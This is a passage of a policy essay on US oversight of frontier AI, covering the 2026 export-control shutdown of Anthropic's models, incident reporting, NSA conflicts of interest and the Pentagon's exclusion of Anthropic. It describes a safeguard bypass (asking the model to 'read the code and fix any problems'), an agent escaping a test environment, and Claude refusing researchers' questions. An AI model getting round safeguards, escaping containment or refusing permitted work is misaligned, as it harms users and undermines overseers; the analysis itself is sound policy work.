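The worry about biased judgement also applies to the force. After his appointment, Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). On the force he both reports how close China is to catching up and decides how much being first should count, whereas on the investment committee he could make the same report but his colleagues would make that decision.

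The worry about extra weight is less serious while the force only writes recommendations. It becomes more serious when the force deals with a particular company, as it did with Anthropic over the visa forms in October. A chairman who has read secret reports about a company is hard to contradict, and the company may not know what he has read.

The force couldn't copy the investment law exactly, since a chairman with no policy role would have little to do. But another senior intelligence official could present the threat analysis, and the charter could promise to protect the analysis's independence. Nothing reported about the charter suggests that it does.

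### How Anthropic's models went offline

The best-documented case of the US government stopping an AI model on national security grounds came before Clayton took office, and intelligence seems to have played a small part in it.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards to stop customers from using that model's hacking ability. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had helped the company spend thousands of hours looking for ways round the safeguards. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release.

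Two days later Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, reportedly warned the administration that users could get past the safeguards. The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, also based on Reuters, describes him as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* identifies Bessent as the government's contact for Amazon. Amazon would not confirm any conversation. Insider.gr's *Amazon* reports that the company told Reuters governments often ask for its views on security risks. Amazon competes with Anthropic in AI models but has also invested in it, so Amazon stood to lose money from a shutdown.

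About 24 hours of talks followed. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which draws on *Politico*, names seven officials who took part, including Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. The officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the weakness was narrow and did not let users bypass the safeguards entirely. The company says officials then gave it 90 minutes to take its models down. A senior White House official said they had spent hours "begging" for cooperation and that export controls were a last resort.

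Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. He ordered the company to get a licence before giving Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night.

### The legal basis and the evidence

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce control emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. Other experts doubted that it applied. Anthropic's customers send questions to a model on the company's computers and never receive a copy, and the export regulations don't cover remote access of that kind. No court decided the question, because Anthropic complied and negotiated.

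News reports differ on the reason Lutnick gave for the restrictions. Reuters reported that he cited a risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries deploying the models. But *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, reports that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters and Bloomberg had both seen the letter. Their accounts probably differ because he named the kind of user he feared, as the law he cited requires, but offered no evidence that such a user had tried to get the models.

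The words "military intelligence" in the letter refer to a possible foreign customer, and don't show that American intelligence agencies had discovered a plot. None of the seven officials NDTV names worked for an intelligence agency, though the NSA may have advised them privately.

The known trigger was a finding that someone had got Fable 5 to look for software flaws by asking it to read the code and fix any problems. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic believed it had seen the underlying report, and found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same minor flaws. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position, and the government never published a test that contradicted it.

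The order was also a poor match for the stated danger. If the worry was Russian or Chinese officers, Commerce had little reason to shut out British customers or Anthropic's Canadian researchers. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that the measure was "not well thought-out".

### How the shutdown ended

Anthropic's technical staff began meeting officials at Commerce on 15 June. The company trained a new classifier, a filter that recognises dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic also said that testers from CAISI called the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The classifier also blocked more harmless programming requests than before.

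The government first let some American organisations that defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. DW reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Commerce can bring the controls back if the company breaks these promises. Cybersecurity News (2026) adds that the department's export bureau had reassessed the risk of diversion to foreign users.

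The filter, the test results and Anthropic's promises had changed in 18 days, but foreign militaries were surely still interested in the models. Intelligence about who wants a model may explain why officials worry, but in this case a repaired safeguard mattered more to the outcome.

Lutnick wrote afterwards that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). The word "approve" is striking because Trump signed an order the same month disclaiming any licensing of new models.

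A slower process like the investment committee's would have protected Anthropic better. It would have required someone to write down the threat and other departments to weigh it, and it would have given the company more than 90 minutes. The administration could reasonably reply that a purchase can wait 105 days but action on a model with hundreds of millions of users can't, since attackers might use a real bypass the same evening. That justifies a short emergency halt, but it is a weak defence of an open-ended order that gave the company no specific evidence. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set up by statute.

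### The plan for reporting AI incidents

After the visa forms, the Super Intelligence Force turned to what companies should report to the government when a model causes harm. According to MeriTalk (2026), Clayton said on 17 October that a timely reporting process was a central priority and that the force was considering making reports mandatory.

He said that if an AI product hacks a website, its developer can't blame the machine: "If your product does that, you are responsible." He also wanted the public to see the government as "the cop on the beat", and in the same interview he called for "candid and comprehensive" conversations with companies. These aims conflict, because companies are more guarded when they talk to a government that polices them.

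By December the force had not announced who would receive the reports. Emil Michael, the defence official who leads its committee on reporting, could propose CISA, which already takes reports of cyberattacks, or the FBI, which would investigate any crime. CAISI would understand the technical details best. The June executive order also provides for a clearinghouse on software vulnerabilities, led by Treasury in consultation with the NSA and others (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*). A router flaw would belong there, but an account of how an agent escaped its test environment would fit less well.

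Clayton has no general power to make an American company report anything. Several other bodies have part of that power.

| Body | What it can require | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | Records and answers from a company under investigation | Incidents it has no reason to ask about |
| CISA, under a 2022 law that requires it to write rules | Reports within 72 hours from operators of critical infrastructure | A developer whose agent did the damage, unless the rules also cover it |
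| Commerce, under its June agreement with Anthropic | Reports of malicious activity | Other companies, and perhaps a model's own mistakes |
| California's emergency services office | Reports of critical safety incidents from large AI developers, usually within 15 days | Less serious incidents |

The reporting requirements in this table probably would not have covered the visa applications, which harmed nobody and involved no attacker. A general federal duty to report such incidents would need a new law.

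### Would companies tell an intelligence chief?

Nobody has measured whether AI companies report more or less to a body led by an intelligence chief, but it probably depends on who is to blame for the problem being reported.

A company that suspects Chinese hackers has good reason to call Clayton, whose agencies may be able to identify them. The company also looks like a victim, so it has less to fear from prosecutors.

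A company whose own agent broke into a hospital has more to lose by reporting it. Its logs may contain customers' conversations, and foreign customers may leave if they learn that the head of American intelligence has received them. The logs may also contain details of an unknown software flaw that the NSA would like to use before anyone repairs it. The company might still report quickly if it expected the story to come out anyway, but it would probably have a lawyer write the report and leave out anything it was unsure about, which is often what other companies most need to know.

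### What pilots tell NASA

Aviation had a similar problem in the 1970s. In 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood the approach instructions and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots. About six weeks after the near miss, on 1 December, a TWA crew misunderstood the same instructions, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

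In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots, invited them to report their mistakes. Many didn't trust the body that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the collection of reports. Its staff remove the names and publish the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid an FAA penalty, although crimes and accidents are excluded. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

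The Super Intelligence Force has almost none of the features that led pilots to trust NASA. Its chairman runs agencies that could exploit what they learn, and one of its vice chairs can sue the companies. NIST would be a closer match to NASA, since it already investigates building collapses without punishing anyone and has CAISI's technical staff. But NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, so Anthropic would be sharing confidential information with the same department whose officials shut down Fable 5.

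The comparison with aviation has limits. Removing a name from a report protects one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but most readers could guess which of a handful of AI companies had an agent that filled in visa forms. Airlines must also report accidents immediately to a separate investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, so confidential reports mostly cover near misses.

AI policy could copy that division. Companies would have to tell CISA about any break-in within a day or two, and could report near misses to NIST in confidence. That would give Clayton his police officer while leaving the candid conversations to a different agency.

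### The FTC chair's two jobs

Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair of the force, has a more direct conflict than Clayton because he also chairs the FTC, which has legal power over the companies. On 30 September Reuters reported that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation of AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Trump named Ferguson to the force four days later.

Ferguson had already addressed the main legal question at a conference on 25 September, where he said he would resist describing AI agents as if they had wills of their own and suggested that the developers who instruct them would be liable for harm. He also said the FTC's power to act against companies that hide data breaches could apply to AI developers, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*.

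Ferguson has previously taken a narrower view of liability. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). He argued that the agency was stretching its authority by punishing a developer for what others might do with a general tool. In August 2026 he said that his FTC concentrated on AI companies that make false claims about their products (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*, 2026). His positions are compatible, because in the recent incidents the developers were running the agents themselves. But they leave a company unsure what the FTC would do if a customer had given the instructions.

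Suppose Larkfield tells the force that one of its agents copied patients' names from a clinic's database. Ferguson, as vice chair, is trying to understand a new kind of accident, but the next morning he returns to an agency that may be investigating Larkfield for that sort of failure. Larkfield knows he can't forget what he hears, so it may not tell the force at all.

The conflict could also help the companies. The force needs their cooperation to make the White House Accord work, and an FTC chair who has spent months negotiating with Larkfield may hesitate to sue it.

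Ferguson could step aside from FTC cases about incidents that companies had reported to the force. Doing so would also protect the agency's cases, because American courts can overturn an FTC decision if a commissioner appears to have judged the facts in advance. But it might leave very few commissioners to vote, because Trump dismissed the two Democratic ones in 2025. Colleagues and staff whom Ferguson had told about a report could also still work on the case.

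The FTC could instead keep the force's papers away from its investigators, but Ferguson oversees those investigators and would still know what the papers said. The simplest solution would be for Trump to replace him on the force with an official who has no cases against AI companies. The force would then lose its closest link to a body that can punish a company, and Clayton's police officer would have to rely on the Justice Department.

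A written rule on how the government may use the reports would probably do the most good. The FTC could promise not to base a case on a prompt and honest report, but still act on evidence from victims or its own inquiries. Companies would have a reason to report incidents, because those that hid one would get no protection. Ropes & Gray (2026) warns of a related risk, that litigants might later subpoena information companies had shared with the software clearinghouse. An FTC promise wouldn't stop the clinic's patients from demanding Larkfield's report in a lawsuit, so Congress would have to decide how far to protect such reports.

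## Agencies that use the technology they assess

The NSA has a conflict of interest because it wants to use the models it tests, whereas Andrew Ferguson's problem is that he takes reports from companies he may have to sue. An agency has the NSA's kind of conflict when it gains from a capability and also judges how dangerous that capability is or who may have it. Nobody has to be dishonest for this to affect the agency's judgment. An officer who has spent a year trying to get into a foreign ministry's network will more easily see the value of a model that can do it than the danger that model poses to a hospital in Ohio.

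The bias could go in either direction. Suppose Larkfield brings the NSA a model that is very good at hacking. Officers who want it quickly might play down the danger so that nothing delays the purchase. They might also exaggerate the danger to keep the model from others, because a hacking tool is more useful to a spy agency when few other people can get it. Outsiders who can't see the tests don't know whether to adjust the agency's estimate of the danger up or down.

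### Why Congress made the NSA an adviser

Congress faced a version of this conflict in the 1980s. In September 1984 President Reagan gave the NSA's director a leading role in computer security across the government, including for information that was sensitive but not classified. Officials, some of them from intelligence agencies, later visited Mead Data Central, which ran the Lexis and Nexis databases, to ask about limiting foreigners' access. Companies and members of Congress began to worry that a military spy agency would control civilian information.

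The Computer Security Act of 1987 gave the National Bureau of Standards, which soon became NIST, the job of writing security standards for civilian federal computers, with technical advice from the NSA. The NSA kept its role in protecting classified and military systems. A House committee argued that an agency with a natural tendency to restrict information was the wrong one to protect civilian data. Another reason not to give the NSA this job is that it reads foreign messages, so it benefits when other people's codes are weak.

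In practice the division was less clear. NIST had few cryptographers of its own, and in 1989 it and the NSA agreed to send security questions to a working group with equal numbers from each agency. Congressional investigators complained that this gave the NSA more influence than Congress had intended.

Executive Order 14409 reverses the roles set in 1987, because the NSA's director makes the determination and NIST only advises on the benchmark. This doesn't violate the 1987 law, which covers the security of federal computers, not tests of commercial products. But the committee's worry about secrecy applies equally to a benchmark for AI models.

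### A random-number generator with a possible back door

The best-known failure of the NIST arrangement is a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Encryption programs need random numbers to make their keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages. The NSA supplied the generator's design, and NIST approved it in 2006 as one of four generators in a new standard.

The generator keeps a secret number, *s*, and uses two published points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*. It multiplies *Q* by *s* to produce its output, and multiplies *P* by *s* to produce its next secret. Multiplying is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the result to *s*. Now suppose that the person who chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P = dQ*. Then

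*d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP*

An eavesdropper who sees the output, *sQ*, can multiply it by *d* to get the next secret and then predict everything the generator will produce. The real generator drops 16 bits of each output, so the eavesdropper has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented this attack at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They didn't claim that anyone had *d*, and they said they weren't accusing NIST of planting a back door. But nobody had explained where *P* and *Q* came from. The standard let users generate their own points, but a product that did so couldn't get the certification required for sale to federal agencies. The generator was also much slower than the other three, so engineers had little reason to choose it.

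NIST left the generator in the standard for six more years. In September 2013 the *New York Times*, using documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, reported that internal NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. That December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. Nobody has published *d*, so the public evidence that the NSA could use the back door is strong but circumstantial.

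Within days of the first of these reports, NIST advised people to stop using the generator and reopened the standard for comment. It dropped the generator from a new draft in April 2014. An outside panel told NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could evaluate the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. In 2015 the NSA's former research director, Michael Wertheimer, called the agency's failure to withdraw its support after 2007 "regrettable".

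Others could also exploit the weakness. Juniper Networks had used the generator in its firewalls with its own point. In 2012 an intruder secretly replaced that point with another, which would have let the intruder decrypt customers' traffic. Juniper didn't announce that it had found the change until December 2015.

### What this implies for a secret benchmark

Shumow and Ferguson could find the problem because NIST had published the mathematics. Outside engineers would have no such way to find an equivalent flaw in the NSA's benchmark for AI models. For example, the agency could leave out a type of attack that it uses itself. Models that were good at this attack might then fall below the threshold, and the companies whose products were exposed would get no early warning. The NSA could also set the threshold low, which would bring more unreleased models within its reach.

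There is no evidence that the NSA has done either, and the comparison with Dual_EC_DRBG has limits. A weakness in the generator directly harmed people whose secrets it helped protect, whereas a bad benchmark only produces a wrong assessment of a model. Outsiders can also test a model once it is on sale, and they may notice that a supposedly harmless one can break into a bank, whereas no one could find *d* from the published points. The order also requires the NSA's director to consult CISA and the National Cyber Director, who don't share all of the NSA's interests.

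However, publication alone did not fix the generator. Specialists had public knowledge of the flaw for six years, but NIST, which could have removed it, relied on the NSA's expertise. CAISI, a small civilian tester that may be unable to check what the NSA tells it, is in much the same position.

### To report a software flaw or keep it

When the NSA discovers a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about, it faces the same choice as GCHQ. It can report the flaw, which protects everyone who uses the software, or keep it for spying.

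The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose software flaws or keep them secret. The Trump administration published the process's charter in November 2017, after hackers had used stolen government tools in attacks around the world (The Washington Times, 2017). The most damaging tool, EternalBlue, exploited a Windows flaw that the NSA had reportedly kept secret for more than five years. The agency warned Microsoft only after losing control of the tool. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, but two months later the WannaCry attack used the flaw against hospitals and companies that had not installed the fix.

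Under the 2017 charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, agencies should disclose cybersecurity flaws unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using them. The process covers only flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known. It begins when an agency submits a description of the flaw, the affected products and a recommendation, according to *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*. Other agencies have five working days to say whether they agree. If they can't settle a disagreement, the Equities Review Board votes. Its members come from about ten bodies, including the defence department, Commerce, Homeland Security, the CIA and ODNI. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council. The board annually reviews flaws it has decided to withhold.

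The board has more members who defend networks or deal with business than a board made up only of intelligence agencies would. But the NSA also acts as its secretariat, as Inside Privacy notes, so the agency with the most to gain from keeping flaws secret handles the paperwork for every case.

Some flaws can escape a vote. According to The Intercept (2016), the FBI bought a way into the iPhone of a gunman in San Bernardino and didn't disclose the details, which led people to question whether the process worked. The 2017 charter recognises that agreements with private partners may restrict what the government can disclose. This could matter for AI because Executive Order 14409 allows nondisclosure requirements when a company gives the government a model. If the NSA uses Larkfield's unreleased model to find a router flaw, the public can't tell whether such an agreement would keep the flaw from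 the board.

Little is known about the outcomes of the votes. In a 2016 talk reported by Fortune (2016), the researcher Jason Healey estimated with moderate confidence that the NSA held dozens of flaws, far fewer than his audience expected. ODNI later told Congress that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had previously kept secret, but the number it still holds is classified.

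### How AI changes the choice

An agency's case for keeping a software flaw secret depends on nobody else finding it. In 2017 researchers at RAND estimated that outsiders discover just under 6 per cent of secretly held flaws in a year, while a Harvard group put the rate of rediscovery at 15 to 20 per cent. At 6 per cent, a flaw has an 88 per cent chance of staying secret for two years (0.94 × 0.94). At 20 per cent, the chance is 64 per cent. If AI models raised the rate to 50 per cent, the chance would fall to 25 per cent.

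Nobody seems to have measured how often rivals find the same flaws since models became good at hacking. The rate has probably risen, especially for flaws that a model found, because a rival can run a similar model on the same software. The gap of roughly four months between Anthropic's model and GLM-5.2 suggests that the rival wouldn't have to wait long for a similar model. The NSA should therefore usually report a flaw that a commercial model found without much help. It has a better case for withholding one that depends on secret knowledge of a foreign military system.

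Public disclosures of software flaws also rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to research by Google's threat analysts described in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Half of the flaws that AI had probably found let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine, compared with 26 per cent of the others. The analysts warned that researchers tend to point AI at sensitive software, which may explain much of the difference.

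If even 1 per cent of August's total had gone to the review board, it would have had 107 cases in a month. The board's deadlines suit a few flaws at a time, and with that many cases its members could easily start approving recommendations without much thought. That would favour the NSA, since an agency recommends what to do with the flaws it finds. In *After the Flood* (2026), Healey and Michael Daniel, who oversaw the process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, argue that it has to change because AI will discover so many flaws.

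Disclosing a software flaw can also help attackers. An AI agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Google's analysts saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of the public announcement, and five more groups within a week. Telling the maker privately and waiting for a patch reduces this risk, but customers still have to install the patch before attackers work out what it fixes.

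### Treasury's clearinghouse

The clearinghouse that Treasury leads under section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 is a second route for handling software flaws that AI finds. The order lets AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure join voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to prevent several teams from scanning the same software, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which to repair first.

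Treasury is a sensible choice for avoiding the NSA's conflict of interest. It doesn't break into foreign networks, and it is responsible for banks, which want flaws repaired. But it has less technical knowledge than CISA and has to rely on outside expertise.

The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, twelve days after the deadline. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) describes a joint project of Treasury, Homeland Security and the Pentagon in which government and industry engineers sort and fix flaws together. Officials wouldn't name the companies taking part. *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (SC Media, 2026) adds that officials had not specified which agency would run the clearinghouse day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, and that the clearinghouse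 can't order anyone to fix flaws.

These gaps give a company that has found a flaw good reason not to report it to Gold Eagle. If Larkfield reports one, the Pentagon's staff may see it before the software's maker has released a fix, and the order doesn't rule out the NSA using it in the meantime. A short published rule that the government will not exploit anything a company reports to Gold Eagle would remove that reason. The NSA would lose little, since the company could have reported the flaw directly to the software's maker.

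*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought the government's promises about Gold Eagle were overblown, although the project could help organisations decide what to repair first. On 28 October Jay Gazlay, a CISA official, said that Gold Eagle was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases and would use AI to sort them. He also said that most flaws "can be safely ignored" (MeriTalk, *CISA Official*). The government does not appear to have published any count of the flaws Gold Eagle has confirmed or helped to repair, so the project's value is still unproven.

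### What the NSA wants the models for

In August 2026, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted access to all AI models and added, "we're going to take advantage of that". According to Defense One, he was explaining the agency's drive to obtain and deploy newer systems for its own work. He also said that people would always have to check that the agency's use of these systems complied with the law.

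The NSA might access a model through the company's own service, install a copy on government computers, or receive it early for a security test. The *New York Times* reported that the agency was already using versions of Anthropic's Mythos experimentally, to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

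In *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model*, Uren (2026) argued in April that the NSA and the military's Cyber Command need access to models from all American AI companies because nobody knows which company will have the best one next. Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5 during the export-control dispute in June, which would give any customer a reason to look for a second supplier.

An agency that receives a model for testing might also want to use it in its own operations. Larkfield hands over its model on 30 January so that the government can assess its dangers. On 5 February, an NSA team might want to use it to look for a way into a foreign ministry's network. Under the order, the government's access should be subject to "use" requirements, so the unpublished framework may well forbid this. If it doesn't, the director would gain an unreleased hacking tool for up to 30 days each time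 he decided a model was covered.

### Anthropic's terms and the defence department

The defence department was Anthropic's customer, and their dispute began over the terms of use. Anthropic had loosened these for national security work but still barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and the company refused on the 26th, according to a timeline in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which is based on the appeals court's opinion.

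Hegseth then announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, and made the determination formal on 3 March. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

He relied on two laws, so two courts could reach opposite results. In August a federal judge in California ruled against his use of a military procurement law. She found that the Pentagon had punished the company for criticising its views on AI, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

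The judges in Washington disagreed about whether a supplier must intend harm to be excluded. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority required only that Hegseth's judgement be reasonable. The department had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. Soldiers might die if a model refused to cooperate during a battle. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but said the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that this law also required malicious intent.

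On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Seventeen former security officials supported the request, including Avril Haines, a former DNI. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their argument that Hegseth decided first and found his reasons afterwards, and that the ruling would discourage other developers from building in safeguards. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The court had not decided two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. The exclusion covers work for the defence department, and other agencies can still buy from Anthropic.

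A customer is entitled to refuse a product that might not do what it needs, and a commander has good reason to want certainty. But Hegseth had a conflict of interest because he was both a buyer who wanted fewer restrictions and the official who judges supply-chain risks. He could therefore go beyond refusing Claude by treating its restrictions as a danger and barring contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other developers negotiating with the department will have noticed that it could do the same to them.

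The NSA, which is part of the same department, obtained exceptions so that it could keep working with Anthropic. These exceptions make it harder to believe that the company is dangerous in general. They are consistent with the narrower claim that Claude is unreliable in combat, because an analyst whose model refuses a request, unlike a soldier in combat, can wait until the next day to try another model.

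### The case for letting users judge

People who use a technology often understand its dangers best. The NSA's hackers know which steps of an attack are difficult, so they can tell whether a model has done something alarming or repeated a textbook exercise. Testers who have never broken into a real network could easily mistake a routine result for an alarming one.

The NSA has also used secret knowledge to protect the public. In the 1970s it advised IBM on the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that banks went on to use for decades. The design included tables that helped it resist a powerful kind of attack, which the designers knew about but academic cryptographers discovered only around 1990. The tables had not been explained, and outsiders had suspected that they hid a weakness. But the NSA also pressed for a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every key. In January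 2020 the agency told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates, rather than keeping the flaw secret for spying.

Early access to models helps defenders. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that Poland's computer emergency team used the company's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software, and that MikroTik's fixes stopped attacks the team had already seen. In a European review of 27 software projects using several companies' models, maintainers confirmed 95 per cent of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. The report is OpenAI's account of its own product, but MikroTik's fixes are public. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* adds that access helps only when defenders can also decide quickly what to fix and then fix it.

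These successes are stronger evidence for early access than for the NSA's control of it. Poland's emergency team and the EU's cybersecurity agency defend networks and don't spy on foreign governments. The American order itself encourages officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate.

### Matching the remedy to the conflict

Using separate testers addresses the conflict most directly, because a tester with no use for a hacking tool has less reason to misjudge it. CAISI and Britain's AISI have shown that this is practical by jointly testing Kimi K3, a Chinese open model. They found it well below the newest frontier models at hacking but above GLM-5.2, according to Aspen Digital. But separate testers can't use flaws that the NSA keeps secret, and they can become as dependent on the agency as NIST was in 2006. CAISI's parent,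 the Commerce Department, also has its own interests because it promotes American exports.

The NSA could most easily improve the secret benchmark by publishing its criteria. It could say that a model is covered if it breaks into a certain share of practice networks with a certain level of defence, and keep the networks themselves secret. Developers could then run similar tests and complain if their results were very different from the NSA's. The criteria wouldn't reveal a deliberate gap in the questions, so someone outside the agency with a security clearance would still have to read the questions.

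Outside review suits decisions about software flaws, because publishing the details of a flaw would defeat the purpose of keeping it secret. The Equities Review Board already provides some outside review, and moving the secretariat from the NSA to CISA or the National Cyber Director would be a modest change. The government could also publish how many flaws it keeps each year and how many of those came from AI models, since an attacker would learn almost nothing from the totals.

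Purchasing needs a firmer separation from assessment. The officials who decide whether Larkfield's model is covered should not work for the office that wants to buy it, and nobody should use a test copy for operations. An independent test would also have helped in judging the defence department's complaint about Claude. A neutral laboratory could give Claude and its competitors the same several hundred lawful military tasks and count how often each refuses. If Claude refused one task in five and the others one in a hundred, Hegseth would have a much better case for excluding it. The appeals court only had to decide whether his fear was reasonable, and nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often it would come true.

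## Whether the head of policy can also supply the facts

As DNI, Jay Clayton tells President Trump how close China is to catching up with American AI. He also chairs the Super Intelligence Force, where he leads a policy that depends on that assessment. American intelligence officers have argued since the 1940s about how separate intelligence and policymaking should be.

### Kent, Kendall and Gates

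The classic case for distance between intelligence and policy comes from Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who managed research for the CIA's wartime predecessor. After the war, the State Department took over his researchers and scattered them among its regional offices, where they worked for policy officials. Kent resigned in 1946 and published *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* in 1949.

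As Davis explains in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, Kent thought analysts should supply knowledge of the outside world and, if policymakers asked, compare possible courses of action without choosing one. He also worried that analysts who didn't know what a policymaker was trying to decide would write useless papers, and he considered this isolation a greater danger than being too close to policymakers. He therefore wanted analysts to have their own organisation but to keep asking policymakers what they needed. He believed good management could solve most problems with working directly for a policy official, such as trivial requests that leave no time for research. But he saw no cure for the tendency to skew analysis towards what the boss hoped or feared.

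Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had briefly run the CIA's Latin American branch, attacked the book in a review the same year. He complained that Kent's analysts treated the future as "a tape all printed up inside a machine" and merely read it out. Kendall wanted them to tell elected leaders which causes of an event the United States could influence. On AI, Kent's analyst might estimate that a Chinese laboratory will match the best American model within a year. Kendall's analyst would add that the date depends mostly on chips rented in Malaysia, which the Commerce Department could restrict.

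Kendall also objected that intelligence officers had to stop their research at the American border even when part of the explanation lay inside the United States. The objection applies well to AI, because Chinese progress depends partly on what American companies sell and release.

Robert Gates, who led the CIA's analysts for much of the 1980s, became the best-known later advocate of closeness. He argued that analysts can't be timely or relevant unless they know the policymakers, their aims and how they reach decisions. Pherson and Pherson describe a limit to this closeness in a textbook for analysts. The analyst sets out the options and says how good the evidence is, then leaves the choice to the policymaker, who also has to consider other sources and how much risk to accept. Clayton has to do the work of both the analyst and the policymaker.

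### What counts as politicization

Politicization means bending intelligence judgements to fit a policy or a policymaker's wishes. In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), the political scientist Joshua Rovner distinguishes direct from indirect manipulation. In direct manipulation, a policymaker orders a change, threatens an analyst or appoints someone who will give the answer they want. Indirect manipulation works through hints. For example, a minister can signal which answer they want by asking the same question repeatedly until the answer changes.

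Rovner thinks leaders are most tempted to do this when they have publicly committed to a policy and face serious opposition at home. They then want intelligence to help them persuade people.

Analysts can also distort their own work. Richard Betts, another political scientist, distinguishes between pressure from above and the bias that analysts themselves bring to a subject. In January 2021, for example, the ODNI ombudsman for analysis, Barry Zulauf, reported to Congress on intelligence about foreign interference in the 2020 election. He found that some analysts had been reluctant to put forward their work on China because they disliked the Trump administration's policies. He also criticised political appointees for altering material on Russia.

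Editing an analyst's paper isn't the same as politicizing it. A former analyst recalled in the Los Angeles Times (1991) that his first paper came back with a single comment, "This stinks", and that he agreed when he found it again years later. An editor who demands better evidence improves a paper. Editing becomes suspicious if the editor demands better evidence only for conclusions that the boss dislikes.

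### What Clayton has said about the AI race

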